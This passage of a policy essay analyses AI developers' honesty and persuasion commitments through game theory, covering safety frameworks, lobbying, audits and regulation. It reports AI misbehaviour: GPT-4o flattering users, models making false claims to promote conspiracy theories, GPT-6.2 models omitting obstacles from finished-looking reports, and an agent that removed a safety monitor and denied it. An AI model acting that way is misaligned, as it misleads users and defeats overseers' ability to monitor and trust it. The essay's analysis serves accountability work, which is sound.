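OpenAI explained that the framework now covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The harm from a tracked danger must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI thought persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of the problems it raises needed solutions from society as a whole. It said it would rely on the Model Spec, its ban on campaigning and its investigations of misuse, and would keep studying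 how persuasive its models are.

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a danger and instead promised to forbid certain persuasive uses of its models. For the dangers it tracks, OpenAI tests each major model before release, publishes the results, and holds back any model above the "High" threshold until it has adequate safeguards. When it only forbids a use, outsiders learn much less about how persuasive its models have become or how often people break the rule.

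Whether persuasion belongs on the list depends on how one judges a stolen election, which might kill nobody but can be very hard to undo. Google agrees with OpenAI that manipulation does its damage slowly and that society can defend itself, yet it kept manipulation in its framework and recommended only moderate security for models that reach the threshold. OpenAI could have done something similar. By August 2026 it was rewriting its framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, but a model approaching a critical threshold for cyberattacks prompted the rewrite.

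### Promises that depend on rivals

The 2025 framework also contains a conditional commitment. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this line, but the conditions are fairly strict. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that loosening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim.

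A developer that promises to keep stronger safeguards than a careless rival can still weaken its own a great deal. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 100, and OpenAI's scored 80 when a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards at 20. OpenAI could drop to 21 and still satisfy that part of the clause. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI itself would judge whether that condition was met.

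The clause covers only the dangers OpenAI tracks. OpenAI removed persuasion from that list, so it has no published right to loosen its rules on manipulation because a competitor did. Google has a similar provision that lets it consider what other public models can do when deciding whether to release a model that has reached the manipulation threshold. If those models are as capable and have poor safeguards, Google reasons that "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

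That reasoning makes sense for a customer seeking a manipulative model, who gains little from a second company's offer if one company already provides such a model. But it fails when a company's model misleads the company's own users. If Grok deceives 1,000 people and Gemini deceives another 1,000, Grok's deception does not reduce the harm from Gemini's.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a different kind of promise when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. The earlier version had committed the company to stop training more capable models if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to keep unilateral commitments while competitors raced ahead.

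The change did not affect Claude's honesty rules, as we would expect from the game theory. A developer may lose very little when its model admits mistakes, but it may lose its place in the market if it stops training for months while others continue. Still, customers have now seen Anthropic withdraw an important promise because of competition, so they should be less sure that it would keep its honesty rules if those rules also put it at a disadvantage.

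### The contest for users

When developers compete for users, the most likely deceptions are flattery and concealed failure. A model can tell a writer that a dull story is brilliant, or tell a programmer that it has fixed a bug when it hasn't.

Flattery can win users at first. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised users excessively and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI later said that small trials had suggested people liked it. Users soon complained and mocked it in public, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Flattery had gained approval in the trials, but users were almost certain to notice it once the model reached everyone. The new Model Spec includes a rule against telling people what they want to hear, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that OpenAI intends to optimize answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue.

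Customers who renew every month give a developer a strong reason to be honest. Suppose it gives next month 0.99 times the weight of this one, that deceiving a customer raises the chance of keeping her this month by four points, and that exposure lowers it by four points in every later month. By the condition for repeated contests, honesty is at least as profitable if

q ≥ g(1 − δ)/(δr) = 0.01/0.99 ≈ 1%.

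If customers never forget a deception, the developer should stay honest even if they notice only one in 100. If they forget after three months, they need to notice about 34% for honesty to remain the better choice. A developer may also give less weight to the future because it expects the race between AI companies to end soon. If it sees a 5% chance each month of the race ending, its monthly discount factor δ falls to about 0.94, and q, the share of deceptions customers notice, must be at least 6% even when they never forget.

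Programmers can easily tell when a model gives them bad code, because it fails when they run it. A person who asks whether a tax plan would help her family may never find out that the answer was slanted. A developer could therefore be scrupulously honest about code but careless about politics and lose few customers. Businesses that test a model's programming skills before signing a contract do little to protect the person asking about taxes.

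### The contests between customers

In contests between customers, the developer supplies a tool to one side. A campaign may want a fabricated video, and a retailer may want a sales chatbot that exaggerates. The developer earns only a fee, even if the video wins votes for the campaign.

Refusing such a customer is cheap for a company that makes most of its money elsewhere, much as Twitter's ban on political ads was. But the refusal may achieve little. Suppose 100 campaigns each want a fake video that would gain them four points. If one developer refuses them all, ten might give up while the other 90 get an equally good video from a competitor. The refusal would then prevent ten deceptions and lose the developer 100 customers. The campaigns' combined gain would fall from 400 points to 360, or to 270 if the competitor's videos were worse and gained only three points each.

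In experiments by Costello and colleagues, models from Anthropic, xAI and Google usually complied with requests to promote a conspiracy theory. If GPT-5.2 ignored such a request, a customer could easily have switched to one of those companies.

The same results are awkward for Anthropic, which had published its constitution before it released Claude Opus 4.6. That model still often made false claims to promote the theories. The researchers had allowed this, but Anthropic's rule protects the people Claude is talking to, and Claude made the false claims to them.

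Models that anyone can download weaken a refusal further, since their developers can't see who uses them or cut anybody off. The refusal may then only delay a deceptive campaign's access to the best technology. If downloadable models are six months behind the best ones, and every leading company refuses, the campaign has to use six-month-old technology, which may hardly matter if it only needs video good enough to fool most viewers.

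A company that runs its models on its own computers can at least see how customers use them. In August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts from Russia that promoted a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), investigators started from AI-generated social media posts and found a website with misattributed academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that made Russia look good. OpenAI thought the campaign had reached fairly small audiences.

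The operators could presumably have switched to another company's model, but OpenAI had also told the public who they were, and switching would not undo that. A developer can therefore raise q for the deceiver by publishing what it finds, but not by silently refusing. It would be much more dangerous for an AI company to publish, a month before an election, what a domestic candidate's staff had typed into ChatGPT. Both parties would have to trust the company to treat them equally.

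Voters who see a fake video rarely know which model made it, so they can't hold the developer responsible. Provenance records, which are attached to a file and describe its origin, could change this. OpenAI is on the steering committee of C2PA, a group that develops a standard for these records. But a campaign that wants to hide its video's origin has good reason to remove the record.

Anthropic's narrower ban is probably better for honest campaigns than OpenAI's complete one. Under a complete ban, a candidate who follows the rules gives up AI altogether, while a rival who ignores them keeps using it. She gives up much less if she may use AI honestly. In the conspiracy experiments, a model arguing against a false theory lost little of its persuasive effect under an accuracy rule. But the narrower ban requires a company to decide which campaign material is deceptive, which is harder than identifying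 campaign material.

### The contest over AI policy

AI companies also try to persuade lawmakers and voters about laws that would bind the companies themselves. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* noted "another wave of money" flowing into AI-focused political action committees. One such group, Leading the Future, which opposes strict state laws on AI, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million in backing from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor safeguards.

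A company's rules for its model don't govern the ads that such groups run. Anthropic tells Claude to give Anthropic's interests no special weight when informing or advising people. If the training worked, a senator's aide could ask Claude whether Anthropic's claims about a bill are fair and get a candid answer. But the constitution doesn't stop a lobbyist from leaving out facts that Claude would disclose.

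Reputation protects people least here. Suppose a company expects one federal law to settle the rules for ten years, and discounts the future by 5% a year. Its δ from one such law to the next is about 0.6. If people detect a quarter of all deceptions, and exposure lowers the company's chance of winning each later contest by four points, its expected loss from deceiving is

0.25 × 4 × 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 points.

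Any deception that improves its chance of winning by more than that is profitable. In the monthly contest for customers, where δ is 0.99, the expected loss with the same q and r would be 99 points spread over the future.

People may well detect less than a quarter of the deception. Much of the debate concerns forecasts, such as how many companies a law would drive abroad, and nobody can prove that a forecast was insincere. Lobbyists have more to lose if caught than advertisers do, because they need the same legislators to take their calls next year, whereas a political group that advertises can close after the election and reopen under another name.

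| Contest | Gain from deceiving (g) | Detection (q) | Reputational loss (r) | Weight on the future (δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For users and business customers | Positive at first, as with flattery | High for code, low for political advice | Large if customers can easily switch | High |
| Between customers who persuade | Possibly large for the customer, small for the developer | Low, since viewers can't see which model made an ad | Small for the developer | High for the developer, low for a candidate near retirement |
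| Over AI policy | Very large if one law decides a lot | Low for forecasts and for ads by outside groups | Larger for lobbyists than for outside groups | Low if the law will last for years |

*Rough judgments from the evidence above.*

An AI company that wanted to promise honesty in its political ads could publish the evidence behind each factual claim, as political advertisers are expected to do under New Zealand's advertising code, and give money only to groups that agreed to do the same. It would give up some freedom to exaggerate that its opponents would keep.

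### Checking whether a model is honest

A promise about a model is easier to check than one about a politician, because a tester can ask the model the same question 1,000 times. In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe released a set of tests for how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec (*Introducing Model Spec Evals*).

*SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit, tested 16 models from six developers against the developers' published rules. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84% of the time and GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's 79% of the time. GPT-4.1 did worse on some important rules, including the one about avoiding political manipulation. In the audit's main comparison, each company's own model judged the answers. This tests whether a company's rules, model and judge are consistent with one another, but the judge may miss the same things as the model it is judging. All these models are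 now old.

Google DeepMind (2026) tested manipulation on people. It measured participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to use no AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model without that instruction. Afterwards it measured their attitudes and behavior again. The study covered how often a model manipulates and how well the manipulation works. A customer who wants to know whether a promise is being kept needs the first figure, while the second is more useful for estimating g.

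Tests before release don't guarantee what people will get. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute could not properly verify the safeguards in the final configuration of GPT-5.5, and concludes, "All we have to rely on is OpenAI's word." *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, similarly criticizes Google's framework for relying on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders.

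In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, would have access like that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements to give more access to METR and three other organizations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Each works within an agreed scope, so it will reveal little about persuasion unless that scope includes it.

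To check an honesty promise, assessors would need the version of the model that the public uses and a large sample of conversations. If a model misleads people in one conversation out of 1,000, an assessor has to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case (the chance of finding none is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%). Other models could do most of the reading, with people checking the conversations those models flag. Assessors would also need to choose the conversations themselves, because a company could otherwise provide only those on topics where deception is unlikely.

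### Breaking a promise by accident

A developer can break an honesty promise without anyone at the company intending to, whereas a candidate usually knows when she is lying. Training a model to be more successful can make it less honest as a side effect, as El and Zou found with sales pitches and campaign statements.

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its new GPT-6.2 models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than their predecessor. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user who reads a report that looks finished will assume that the model had the file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool substantially reduced these omissions. In October, Constantin had recalled a more striking case that OpenAI had disclosed, in which one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing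 so.

OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. This is candid, but it makes the promise very hard to break, because any particular lie can count as a gap between the aim and the current model. A promise about the company's own actions would be more useful to customers. The company could promise to publish how often its model misleads people in a fixed set of tests, tell users when the rate rises, and withdraw any model that exceeds a stated limit. xAI's limit of one half is undemanding, but xAI could at least fail to meet it.

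Publishing such figures could put the honest company at a disadvantage. If OpenAI reports that its models hide obstacles and a competitor reports nothing, a careless buyer may conclude that the competitor's models are more honest. Campaigns that disclosed their use of AI faced the same problem with viewers who distrusted the label. Requiring all companies to publish their results would remove this disadvantage.

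### How much the shared rules cover

The European Union has gone furthest toward such a duty. In April 2025 Fortune reported that the EU, while working on its AI rules, was moving to make mandatory tests for disinformation voluntary. But the final code of practice for general-purpose AI, published that July, lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess. The others are loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

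Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers manipulation, and Meta refused to sign. Google added a manipulation threshold to its safety framework two months after the code appeared. The code may have influenced that decision, although Google also had its own reasons to study manipulation. Companies that don't sign must still show they comply with the EU's AI Act, which also bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm.

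The ban covers large campaigns of manipulation better than everyday dishonesty. A chatbot that flatters a writer or conceals a missing file doesn't distort the beliefs of a whole population, and the harm to any one user may be too small for the ban to apply.

In the United States, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, in September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord includes Meta, unlike the EU code. But auditors need a standard to audit against, and both they and the safety teams could do all their work without looking at persuasion. The companies could still ask for the minimum standards to cover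 it.

Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November. According to The Next Web, the companies promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The phrase "where appropriate" allows a signer to decide against outside testing for manipulation. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

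None of these arrangements would do much to prevent deception in the contest over AI policy. A company could pass every audit of its model while funding a group that runs misleading ads against the law requiring those audits.

### Promising alone or waiting for rivals

A developer has good reason to promise its own users honesty without waiting for rivals to do the same. Users benefit from every conversation in which its model doesn't mislead them, whatever rivals do, and where customers can check the answers, honesty should lose the developer little business. A written promise also lets outsiders test whether the developer keeps it. *SpecEval* could audit companies against their own rules only because those companies had published them.

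A company can rewrite its promise when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic did this with its scaling policy, and OpenAI replaced much of the Model Spec within a year. A company can partly address this problem by making its promise harder to withdraw. It could commit to giving six months' notice before weakening an honesty rule, keep old versions public, and let outside assessors comment on the change. Notice wouldn't stop the company from weakening the rule, but customers would have time to leave first, so r would be larger.

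Waiting makes more sense when a refusal would mainly send customers elsewhere. A company that turns away every sales chatbot that tends to exaggerate could lose a lot of business to competitors, and shoppers would hear the same exaggerations from another model. If the company shrank enough, it would also have less influence on industry norms. On this view, it should work toward a common rule instead, as StubHub eventually did with ticket fees.

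A developer that waits for every rival to make the same promise will wait forever, because anyone can already download models with unrestricted licenses, and nobody can recall them. It would do better to name the few companies whose models a deceptive customer would otherwise use. It could promise to refuse certain kinds of deceptive work as soon as those companies did, and invite them to agree on an assessor who would test all their models with the same requests. Fabricated footage of candidates would be a sensible place to start, because the requests are easy to recognize and the companies would lose little revenue by refusing them.

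The companies that fund opposing sides of the AI debate could make an agreement modeled on Scott Brown and Elizabeth Warren's pledge about outside ads. If an independent panel found a group's ad misleading, the company that funded the group would donate the cost of the ad to a charity chosen by the other side.
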